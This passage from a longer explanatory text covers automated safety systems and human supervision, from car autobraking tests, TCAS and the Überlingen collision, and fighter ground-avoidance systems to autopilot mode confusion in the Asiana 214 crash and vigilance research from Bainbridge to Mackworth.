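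*High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (Smith, 2025) describes tests in which IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards pedestrian dummies at night. The Honda and the Mazda hit most of the dummies. Both slowed for one in black clothing but ran into one wearing reflective strips without slowing. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every test except one, in which the dummy also wore reflective clothing. Reflective strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognize a person quickly. IIHS's researchers think the strips confused the sensors, though they could not confirm it. Drivers and AEB can have trouble detecting different pedestrians, so together they cover more cases than either would alone.

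Automatic braking is improving faster at avoiding other cars. IIHS introduced a tougher, higher-speed test in 2024, and only three of the first ten small SUVs did well in it. Less than a year later, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles it tested earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). But most of the vans and heavy pickups that IIHS tested in 2026 got a poor rating for avoiding other vehicles, Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks* reports. Automatic braking can also fail at junctions. When the American motoring club AAA tested four 2026 models, three failed to avoid a vehicle that turned into their path, according to Automotive Fleet.

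### The American braking standard

Almost every new car sold in the United States already has AEB. Twenty carmakers volunteered in 2016 to fit it, and by the end of 2023 each had it on at least 95 per cent of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. But carmakers decided for themselves how well it had to work. Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to set minimum performance requirements, and the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024.

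National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main requirements. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. At the higher speeds, it may still hit the vehicle or pedestrian. Testers check pedestrian braking in daylight and in darkness. They also check for false activations by driving the car over a steel plate and between parked cars.

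NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the agency to reconsider, but the agency made only small changes. In January 2025 the alliance sued, arguing that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the standard.

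Carmakers object mainly to the requirement to avoid contact at 62 mph, which they predict will cause erratic braking that frustrates drivers. They have a commercial interest in a weaker rule, but the arithmetic of braking and swerving partly supports their objection. To meet the requirement at high speed, the software must brake earlier, when its predictions are less certain. Better sensors can reduce this problem, and the improvement in IIHS's ratings suggests that carmakers could have been doing more.

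The deadline for most carmakers remains 1 September 2029 unless NHTSA adopts a final rule changing it. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the extension as done, but the proposal is still open for comment. NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It also wants data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

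Safety campaigners see the same test results as a reason not to delay. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The number of lives that would be lost by waiting two more years is hard to estimate, but it would be well below 720. The figure of 360 a year assumes that the improved systems have spread through the whole fleet, which takes many years whenever it starts.

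### The collision over Überlingen

Drivers can override automatic emergency braking (AEB) because they may know something the sensors did not detect. Aviation once took a similar view of its own collision-avoidance system but abandoned that view after an accident.

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, sends a radio signal about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply, which also contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS then works out the time to closest approach, much as automatic emergency braking does, but with tens of seconds left instead of one or two. It first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look out for another aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory with a spoken command such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach.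 When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both and working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled part of his collision-warning equipment and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

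The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the command was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS commands on his screen, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

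The controller's instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet (340 metres) by the time the aircraft collided, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS commands would also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

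German investigators found in 2004 that the rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an addition. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend and the other obeyed a TCAS command to descend.

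In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, amended its procedures to make clear that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller. The controller must not interfere until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Pilots may still refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft, for instance by flying it into a mountain. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre on autopilot, but in most cockpits TCAS isn't connected to the controls, so a pilot has to carry out the command.

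### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

Fighter pilots sometimes pass out in hard turns, which drain blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a spoken command. Others become so disoriented or so absorbed in a target that they don't react to a warning about the ground. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS).

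Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system takes the controls only when that path is about to touch a safety margin above the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

The designers had to win over pilots who fly close to the ground on purpose. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid the collision. The system therefore intervenes only after a competent pilot who meant to pull out would have done so. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

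In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) started to pull the aircraft up. The student regained consciousness and flew home. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit Auto-GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. This count is easier to believe than most counts of accidents avoided, because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading and how many seconds remained before impact.

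### When to obey the machine

Automatic braking and Auto-GCAS act on their own, but the driver or pilot can cancel the action. TCAS generally cannot act, and the pilot must follow its instructions. In all three, the system's output takes precedence in the last seconds unless someone has a definite reason to reject it, and the justification is much the same.

Automatic braking and similar systems respond to dangers that can be detected from a few quantities, such as distance, closing speed or height above terrain, which instruments measure better than people do. The time left is too short for a person to notice, think and act. A single simple response is nearly always right, and the system can choose it without knowing why the other aircraft is there or what the driver was looking at. The action lasts only seconds, so a mistaken one usually does limited harm. MCAS, the software that pushed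 down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX in two fatal crashes, lacked several of these safeguards, since it relied on a single sensor and could repeat its correction many times.

The conditions also explain why drivers should be freer to override AEB than pilots are to override TCAS. TCAS receives the other aircraft's identity and altitude from its transponder, whereas a car's software has to work out from an image whether a dark shape is a person or a shadow. A wrong altitude could still produce a wrong command, but a transponder reply can mislead in far fewer ways than an image of a city street at night. TCAS also has to coordinate two crews who cannot consult each other, so a pilot who departs from its command on a reasonable hunch may turn towards the other aircraft. A driver who cancels a false activation does not disrupt a manoeuvre coordinated with anyone else.

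These results would not justify automating the rest of driving. PARTS counted only crashes in which a car struck the one ahead, and its 49 per cent figure is the reduction in the few such crashes that drivers failed to avoid on their own. Those drivers had already handled almost every slowing car and red light without AEB having to act.

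## The airliner autopilot and the work of the crew

An airliner's autopilot does most of the flying, whereas automatic braking in a car leaves almost all of the driving to the driver. Two pilots set the autopilot's targets, watch what it does and prepare for the next change. The autopilot does many separate jobs, and a crew that misjudges which of them the autopilot is doing can get into trouble even when all the equipment is working.

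### Loops within loops

The innermost control loop of an autopilot holds the aircraft's attitude: its pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and its bank (how far the wings tilt). Gyroscopes measure both many times a second, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces on the tail and wings to correct any difference from the target. With this loop alone, an aircraft would stay upright but could drift from its height and course.

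An outer loop sets the target attitude. Suppose the crew has selected 10,000 feet and the aircraft is flying at 300 knots, 200 feet too low. The outer loop converts the shortfall into a climb rate, perhaps 500 feet a minute, and that rate into a pitch target about one degree higher. The inner loop then raises the nose to match. As the shortfall shrinks, the outer loop reduces the climb rate, and the aircraft levels off smoothly. Turns work the same way, with bank in place of pitch.

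The system also includes an autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, and a flight management computer, which stores the route as a list of points with heights and speeds. The computer passes the points to the outer loop one at a time. When the autopilot is off, a display called the flight director can still show the system's pitch and bank targets as bars on the pilot's screen, so the pilot can follow them by hand.

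Pitch and thrust both affect speed and height. If a pilot raises the nose and leaves the thrust alone, the aircraft slows down and either climbs or descends less steeply. Designers therefore have to choose whether pitch or thrust controls speed, and their choice varies by mode. The table shows three modes of the Boeing 777.

| Mode | What the autopilot does with pitch | What the autothrottle does with thrust |
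|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Holds the selected rate of climb or descent | Holds the selected airspeed |
| Flight level change | Holds the selected airspeed | Adds thrust to climb, or reduces it to idle to descend |
| Approach | Follows a radio beam down to the runway | Holds the selected airspeed |

Pilots choose modes and dial in targets on a panel below the windscreen. The flight mode annunciator, a strip along the top of each pilot's main display, shows the active modes in abbreviations such as "FLCH SPD".

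### A flight from gate to runway

At the gate, one pilot enters the route, cruising altitude, aircraft weight and forecast winds into the flight management computer. The other pilot checks the entries against the flight plan, because the autopilot will fly accurately to a wrong point if one is entered. The crew also calculates the takeoff speeds, and the captain decides whether the weather, the fuel and the condition of the aircraft allow the flight to depart.

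Pilots steer the aircraft to the runway and nearly always take off by hand, while the autothrottle sets the thrust. If something goes wrong early in the takeoff run, the captain has a second or two to decide whether to stop. Once the aircraft is safely climbing, a pilot switches on the autopilot. The crew retracts the wheels and flaps and dials in each altitude that air traffic control permits. The autopilot levels off at the dialled altitude even if the stored route goes higher.

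The pilots need to make few inputs during the cruise. They compare the remaining fuel with the plan, steer around storms and keep track of where they could land if they had to.

The computer works out where the descent should begin, but the aircraft will not leave its cruising altitude until a pilot has dialled in a lower one. Controllers often change the plan during the descent, for example by ordering a slower speed, a turn or a pause, and the crew has to switch between the stored route and targets on the panel. The pilots also extend the flaps and wheels in stages, and airlines require them to check at a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, that the aircraft is at the right speed and on the right path. If it isn't, they should climb away and try again (a go-around). In ordinary weather, a pilot switches off the autopilot before touchdown and lands by hand.

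### Landing automatically

Automatic landing exists mainly so that aircraft can land in fog. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing on a passenger flight in 1965, and most large airliners can now land automatically.

The aircraft follows two radio beams from the ground, which form the instrument landing system (ILS). The localizer marks the runway centreline, and the glideslope marks a descent path of about three degrees. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground. At about 50 feet, the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown, and the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle. Many aircraft then use the localizer to stay on the centreline as they slow down. The pilots select reverse thrust and steer off the runway.

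A failure a few seconds before touchdown would leave a pilot very little time to take over, so the aircraft needs spare equipment. In the simpler system, called fail-passive, two autopilot channels check each other and disconnect if they disagree. The aircraft stays steady, but a pilot has to take over, so the crew must see enough of the runway before descending below a set height. A fail-operational system has enough channels to identify the faulty one and finish the landing with the rest, so in the last seconds before touchdown it provides its own fallback, as a level 4 car does.

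The airport must provide unusually accurate beams, backup power, bright runway lighting and instruments that measure visibility along the runway. Controllers must also keep aircraft and vehicles away from the antennas, because large metal objects distort the beams. This slows traffic, so airports do it only in poor visibility. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines 777 landed automatically at Munich when this protection was not in force. An aircraft taking off ahead of it disturbed the localizer beam, and the 777 veered off the runway onto the grass, but nobody was hurt.

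Crews need special training and regular practice to use automatic landing. Before the approach, the pilots confirm that the aircraft, the airport and the wind are within limits, and on the way down they watch the annunciator for each expected change of mode. Airlines rely on automatic landing in the thickest fog, but Boeing's usual crosswind limit for it is around 25 knots. Pilots can land by hand in considerably stronger crosswinds, so airlines rely on them when the wind is strongest.

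### Mode confusion

A mode error occurs when someone does the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, classes it as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Mode confusion is the wider problem of not knowing what the automation is doing or what it will do next.

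An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, most likely because of a mode error. The pilots used the same knob and small display to set either the angle or the rate of descent. A setting of 3.3 meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet a minute in the other. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 800 feet a minute. The investigators thought the crew had probably wanted the angle and got the rate. The aircraft descended about four times as steeply as it should have and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate as a four-digit number.

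The Strasbourg crash involved a wrong input, but an autopilot can also change mode without any input from the pilot. Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this makes mode errors a harder problem in aircraft than in a word processor, which changes mode only when the user does something. An autopilot may change mode because it has reached a target altitude, or to keep the speed within safe limits, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

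Their evidence came from several studies of the Boeing 737-300. At one airline, 135 pilots answered a questionnaire. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Only about 15 per cent of the airline's 737-300 pilots replied, so the percentages may be too high. In one incident they described, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller stopped them at 29,000. They never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer, so the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started to descend. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. The aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

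Sarter and Woods also put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before takeoff, an instructor asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, that aircraft's autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for. The pilots only described the procedure, and some said later that they would have held the levers back anyway, though a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has less reason to hold them.

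### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the aircraft had no mechanical fault that contributed to the crash. Lacagnina (2014) used the official report to trace the approach minute by minute in *Mismanaged Descent*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine.

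The pilot at the controls, who was training as a 777 captain, had nearly 10,000 hours of flying experience but only 33.5 hours on airline flights in that aircraft. The instructor beside him had long experience of the 777 but was on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The airport's glideslope beam was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. The trainee had not yet done this on an airline flight in a 777.

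A three-degree path descends about 318 feet per nautical mile. Air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots, or three miles a minute, until five miles from the runway. At that speed, an aircraft has to descend at roughly 1,000 feet a minute just to stay on the path. The 777 had ended up above the path while slowing down, because the autopilot had raised the nose to lose speed and the descent had nearly stopped. The pilot then selected a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute, briefly 1,500, and then 1,000 again. About five miles out, the aircraft was still 450 feet too high.

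The pilot had also dialled in 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they had to go around, as is normal practice. But he then selected flight level change mode, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the autothrottle added thrust and the autopilot raised the nose to begin a climb.

The pilot switched off the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. In flight level change mode, moving the levers by hand switches the autothrottle to hold mode, which leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The autopilot was no longer controlling speed with pitch, and the autothrottle was not controlling it with thrust, so only the pilot could keep the aircraft from slowing down. He thought the autothrottle was still doing it. The annunciator displayed "HOLD", but none of the three pilots noticed.

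At 500 feet the approach was worse than the instruments suggested. The aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, and it was at its target speed of 137 knots only momentarily, because it was slowing rapidly. The engines were still at idle, turning at 24 per cent of full speed when a steady approach needed about 56, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Either the engine speed or the descent rate should have led the crew to go around. They continued the approach, as crews do in about 97 per cent of unstable approaches, according to industry figures that Lacagnina cites.

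At about 220 feet, four red lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was much too low. The instructor said, "It's low," and the pilot raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. A warning sounded at 120 knots. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, but jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle. The aircraft was 39 feet up and flying at 103 knots when the stall warning began to shake the control column. About three seconds later, the aircraft hit the seawall.

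The pilot told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working". He was also relying on a feature pilots call wake-up, which automatically engages a standby autothrottle if the speed gets too low. Wake-up does not operate in hold mode because the autothrottle is already engaged. Other Asiana pilots had similar misunderstandings. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA test pilot had also expected a similar system on the Boeing 787 to wake up in the same situation and found that it did not. The head of training at a large 777 operator told investigators he did not think crews widely knew of the limitation.

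According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the probable cause of the crash was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. Contributing factors were the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, fatigue, and poor supervision by the instructor. Asiana accepted that the crew should have watched the speed. It also argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to protect them and that the aircraft's designers should have made it do so, according to KQED.

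The NTSB was right to put the crew's errors first, because the speed was on display throughout the roughly 30 seconds between 500 feet and the seawall, and checking it is a basic part of any landing. But those errors would have been much less dangerous in an aircraft whose automation followed simpler rules. The pilots were following an informal Asiana practice of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on, but they never had both off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots. Very few pilots could be expected to work that out during an approach.

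### Norman's argument about feedback

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989; published by the Royal Society in 1990) argued that the fault in accidents like this lies in how little information the automation gives the crew. People often conclude instead that aircraft have too much automation.

His main example was a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in 1985. Its outer right engine slowly lost power, which would normally pull an aircraft to the right. The autopilot corrected for the pull, adding more correction as the imbalance grew, and the flight seemed almost normal until the autopilot could add no more. The aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

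Norman asked his readers to imagine two flights with the same growing fault. The captain has handed control to an autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on the other. The first officer would probably soon say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain has delegated the flying in both cases, but only the first officer's remark gives the captain a chance to look for the cause while there is still time.

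The comparison slightly overstates how well first officers communicate, since a human colleague can be as uninformative as an autopilot. Norman described a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer didn't intervene when the captain stopped answering callouts. The captain rarely answered them anyway, and he was also the president of the airline. No automation was involved, which Norman took as further evidence that poor communication is the real problem.

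Simply displaying more information would not have solved the problem, because in each of Norman's cases the crew could in principle have seen the signs. On another flight he described, fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot was turning the control wheel further and further to keep the aircraft level. Nobody noticed the wheel until the flight engineer questioned a fuel gauge reading. When Norman and his colleagues informally recreated the incident in a simulator, the engineer again missed the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original flight.

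Norman wanted automation that would comment on a developing problem as a good colleague does. He thought that a warning for any one known fault would be easy to program, but that nobody knew how to program warnings for faults in general. Adding an alarm for each fault would make matters worse, because crews already had too many alarms. He concluded that automation should be either simpler or considerably more intelligent.

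His argument explains much, but not all, of what happened on Asiana 214, where the only direct notice that automatic speed control had stopped was the word "HOLD" on a crowded display. A pilot who reads "HOLD" but believes that the autothrottle will resume controlling the speed if necessary will not be alarmed. Better feedback would have to describe the consequence, for example that nothing was controlling the speed. The pilots would still have needed to understand the system well enough to choose the right mode.

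### Changes in cockpits and training

Regulators have been working on these problems since the 1990s. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode and the crew pushed against the autopilot as it raised the nose. The accident prompted the FAA (1996) to study how crews and automation interact. The FAA and the industry later set up the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) to look at the subject again, and it made another 18 recommendations.

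Some design changes respond directly to the accidents. Newer displays draw a box around a mode for several seconds after it changes, and many show the aircraft's descent path from the side, so that the crew can see at a glance whether it is too high. The NTSB also called for a low-speed alert suited to approaches. The 777's alert was designed to prevent stalls in the cruise. Its threshold did not depend on the aircraft's height or on how long the engines need to respond, and at the Asiana flight's speed and height it came too late. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have an alert closer to what the NTSB wanted, a spoken "speed, speed, speed" whose threshold depends partly on how quickly the aircraft is slowing down.

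Other changes concern what pilots say and practise. Airbus and Boeing both recommend that pilots announce mode changes aloud, so that neither pilot misses one. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, found mixed evidence that this works, and noted that it helps only if pilots think about the words as they say them. Asiana's procedures required such announcements, but the pilot did not announce that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) now advises airlines to train crews in monitoring, in managing the automation and in flying by hand, a skill that pilots can lose if they rarely use it.

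Mode errors still happen. When the FAA published a draft of that guidance, it said there were still vulnerabilities in how crews managed automation after two decades of major improvements, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*. Thailand's regulator, CAAT, gave a similar warning in its *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects* (2023), and Barshi, citing research published as recently as 2024, wrote that automation still surprises the people supervising it. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and it is hard to say how common mode errors are or whether they are becoming rarer, because most end harmlessly when somebody notices and selects another mode. The same regulators credit automation with much of the long improvement in airline safety, so it has been very beneficial overall despite the errors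 that remain.

### What the crew still does

Pilots do some parts of a routine flight by hand because the automation on most airliners doesn't cover them. These include taxiing, takeoff, extending the flaps and wheels, and landing when the aircraft, airport or wind doesn't meet the requirements for automatic landing. Engineers could in principle automate most of this work, and have already automated landing, which is probably the hardest part.

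The crew's decisions would be harder to replace. Pilots decide whether to depart, how to get around a storm, when to divert and whether to abandon an approach. They also turn a controller's spoken instructions into autopilot targets and modes, dozens of times on a busy flight. One pilot checks the other's entries. This check is often the only protection against a wrong target, and any plan to fly airliners with a single pilot would have to replace it.

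On nearly every flight, the crew also has to monitor an autopilot that is working properly. Asiana's pilots failed to do this within a few minutes, during the busiest stage of the flight and with the runway in view. A long cruise gives a crew far more time to notice a problem, but they also have to keep checking instruments that hardly ever show one.

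## Why people watch reliable machines badly

In the early 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and that automating a job can make the part left to people harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper is still the usual starting point for discussing whether a supervisor can notice a problem and act in time.

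### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who tries to remove the human operator because they see operators as unreliable and inefficient. The designer automates whatever they can and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including watching the automation for faults and taking over when it fails.

She thought that watching was close to impossible. She cited laboratory studies as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators may also be unable to tell whether the computer's decisions are right, because it considers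 more factors than they can, and does so faster. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operators are poorly placed to check its decisions.

Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. People who control a plant by hand keep a running picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking the controls to build up that picture. An operator who has to act at once after hours of watching lacks it, and their manual skills may have faded too. She called the monitoring job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She found it ironic that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

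Although each step is open to objection, the argument has lasted well. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

Designers have other reasons to automate, such as cost and comfort, and sometimes the person is the weaker part. Cars with automatic braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), however, argues that engineers are wrong to treat human variability as a liability, because procedures, training and automation would rarely work without people who adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge had herself noticed that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

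The tasks left to people need not be arbitrary either. In a burning building, firefighters make the elevator decisions that they make better than the controller, which handles the rest. Bainbridge also accepted that a machine should shut itself down if that is simple and cheap. Her argument is therefore strongest for aircraft and other machines that cannot just stop.

Bainbridge also overstated how hard it is to check a computer, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Any pilot can see that the speed is well below its target without being able to calculate an autopilot's control movements many times a second. She partly allowed for this when she wrote that operators could judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable overall. The crew of Asiana 214 could easily have checked their speed but failed to do so in time, which is a problem of attention.

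### Vigilance, complacency and situation awareness

Researchers use three terms to discuss problems with a supervisor's attention. Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long watch. Complacency is checking the automation less often than its reliability warrants. Situation awareness is noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next.

Suppose an aircraft is slowly leaking fuel. A flight engineer who checks the gauge every few minutes, but after three hours no longer notices that one tank is emptying faster, has a vigilance problem. One who checks it once in three hours because the tanks have never leaked is probably complacent. One who reads the gauge correctly, but doesn't realize that the aircraft can no longer reach its destination, has lost situation awareness. These problems often occur together, since an engineer who rarely checks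 the gauge will soon have an outdated picture of the flight. They don't all have the same remedy, though, because rest might help the first engineer but wouldn't help the second.

### Mackworth's clock

The half-hour limit comes from research that Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the aim was to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Mackworth had servicemen watch a six-inch pointer that moved round a dial in steps, like the second hand of a clock. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the men had to report it. Their accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then fell more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session.

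This decline, the vigilance decrement, is one of the most repeatable findings in psychology. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports it in rats and jumping spiders as well as people. But in results the review plots from three laboratories, people still caught between about half and three quarters of the signals at the end of watches lasting 80 to 120 minutes. Bainbridge's claim that effective watching becomes impossible after half an hour is therefore too strong, though a supervisor who misses a quarter of all failures is not a dependable safeguard.

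Psychologists still disagree about exactly what gets worse. In signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people distinguish signals from non-signals, each look produces an impression of some strength, and the observer reports a signal if the impression exceeds a threshold. Suppose that impressions from real signals are on average two standard deviations stronger than the rest. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the observer catches 84 per cent of signals and gives a false alarm on 16 per cent of the other looks. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation, the observer catches only 69 per cent of signals, but false alarms fall to 7 per cent. The observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before but is more reluctant to report a signal.

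Experiments published in 1963 gave conflicting results. One pair of researchers found that the threshold rose during a watch, and another pair found that sensitivity itself fell. The 2025 review concludes that a rising threshold is common and that lost sensitivity is harder to establish, partly because people in many modern tests give so few false alarms that the two are hard to tell apart. People may also stop paying attention for short periods. A 2022 reanalysis of a large set of results found that these lapses were a better explanation than lost sensitivity.

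People's expectations probably explain part of the rise in the threshold. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then cut back their reports to match the rate they actually see. In another experiment, people caught more signals when signals were more frequent, but also gave more false alarms. Both results suggest that people supervising a machine that almost never fails may be more likely to miss a failure when it happens.

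### Steady automation and a busy operator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on people supervising automation, which Mackworth's test did not include. In these experiments, 40 people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some of these, and the participants were supposed to catch them.

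The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at catching malfunctions the routine had missed. When participants only had to monitor, they caught malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

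The participants were therefore able to see the malfunctions but gave their attention to the other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, which may be a little harsh, because attending to the steering is sensible if the steering matters more, and the experiment doesn't show how much checking would have been best. High reliability wasn't the whole explanation either, since the constant group included people whose routine was unreliable throughout.

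People who only monitored performed well, which is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's results, since his participants also had a single task and still got worse. The sessions were shorter than his and used different displays and signals, but the experiments don't establish which difference mattered. They do suggest that how many other jobs a supervisor has may matter as much as how long they have been watching.

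### Losing track of the situation

A person can also notice a failure promptly and still not know what to do about it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), students did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The system did varying amounts of the work and then failed. Students with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The level of control they had kept mattered considerably, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a route to passively receiving one.

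Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions such as how high the aircraft is. In a later presentation, Endsley pointed out that the supervisor of an automated system has to keep track of both the state of the system and the state of the automation, and the Asiana pilots had lost track of the automation.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it automated more of a stage of the work, or a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the rank correlation between degree of automation and performance. A value of +1 would mean that performance improved with each step up in automation, and −1 that it got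 worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

In experiments, more automation tended to help in normal use and to hurt after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. But the results varied widely. The degree of automation had no effect on situation awareness in four of the 11 experiments that measured it, and awareness was better with more automation in two others.

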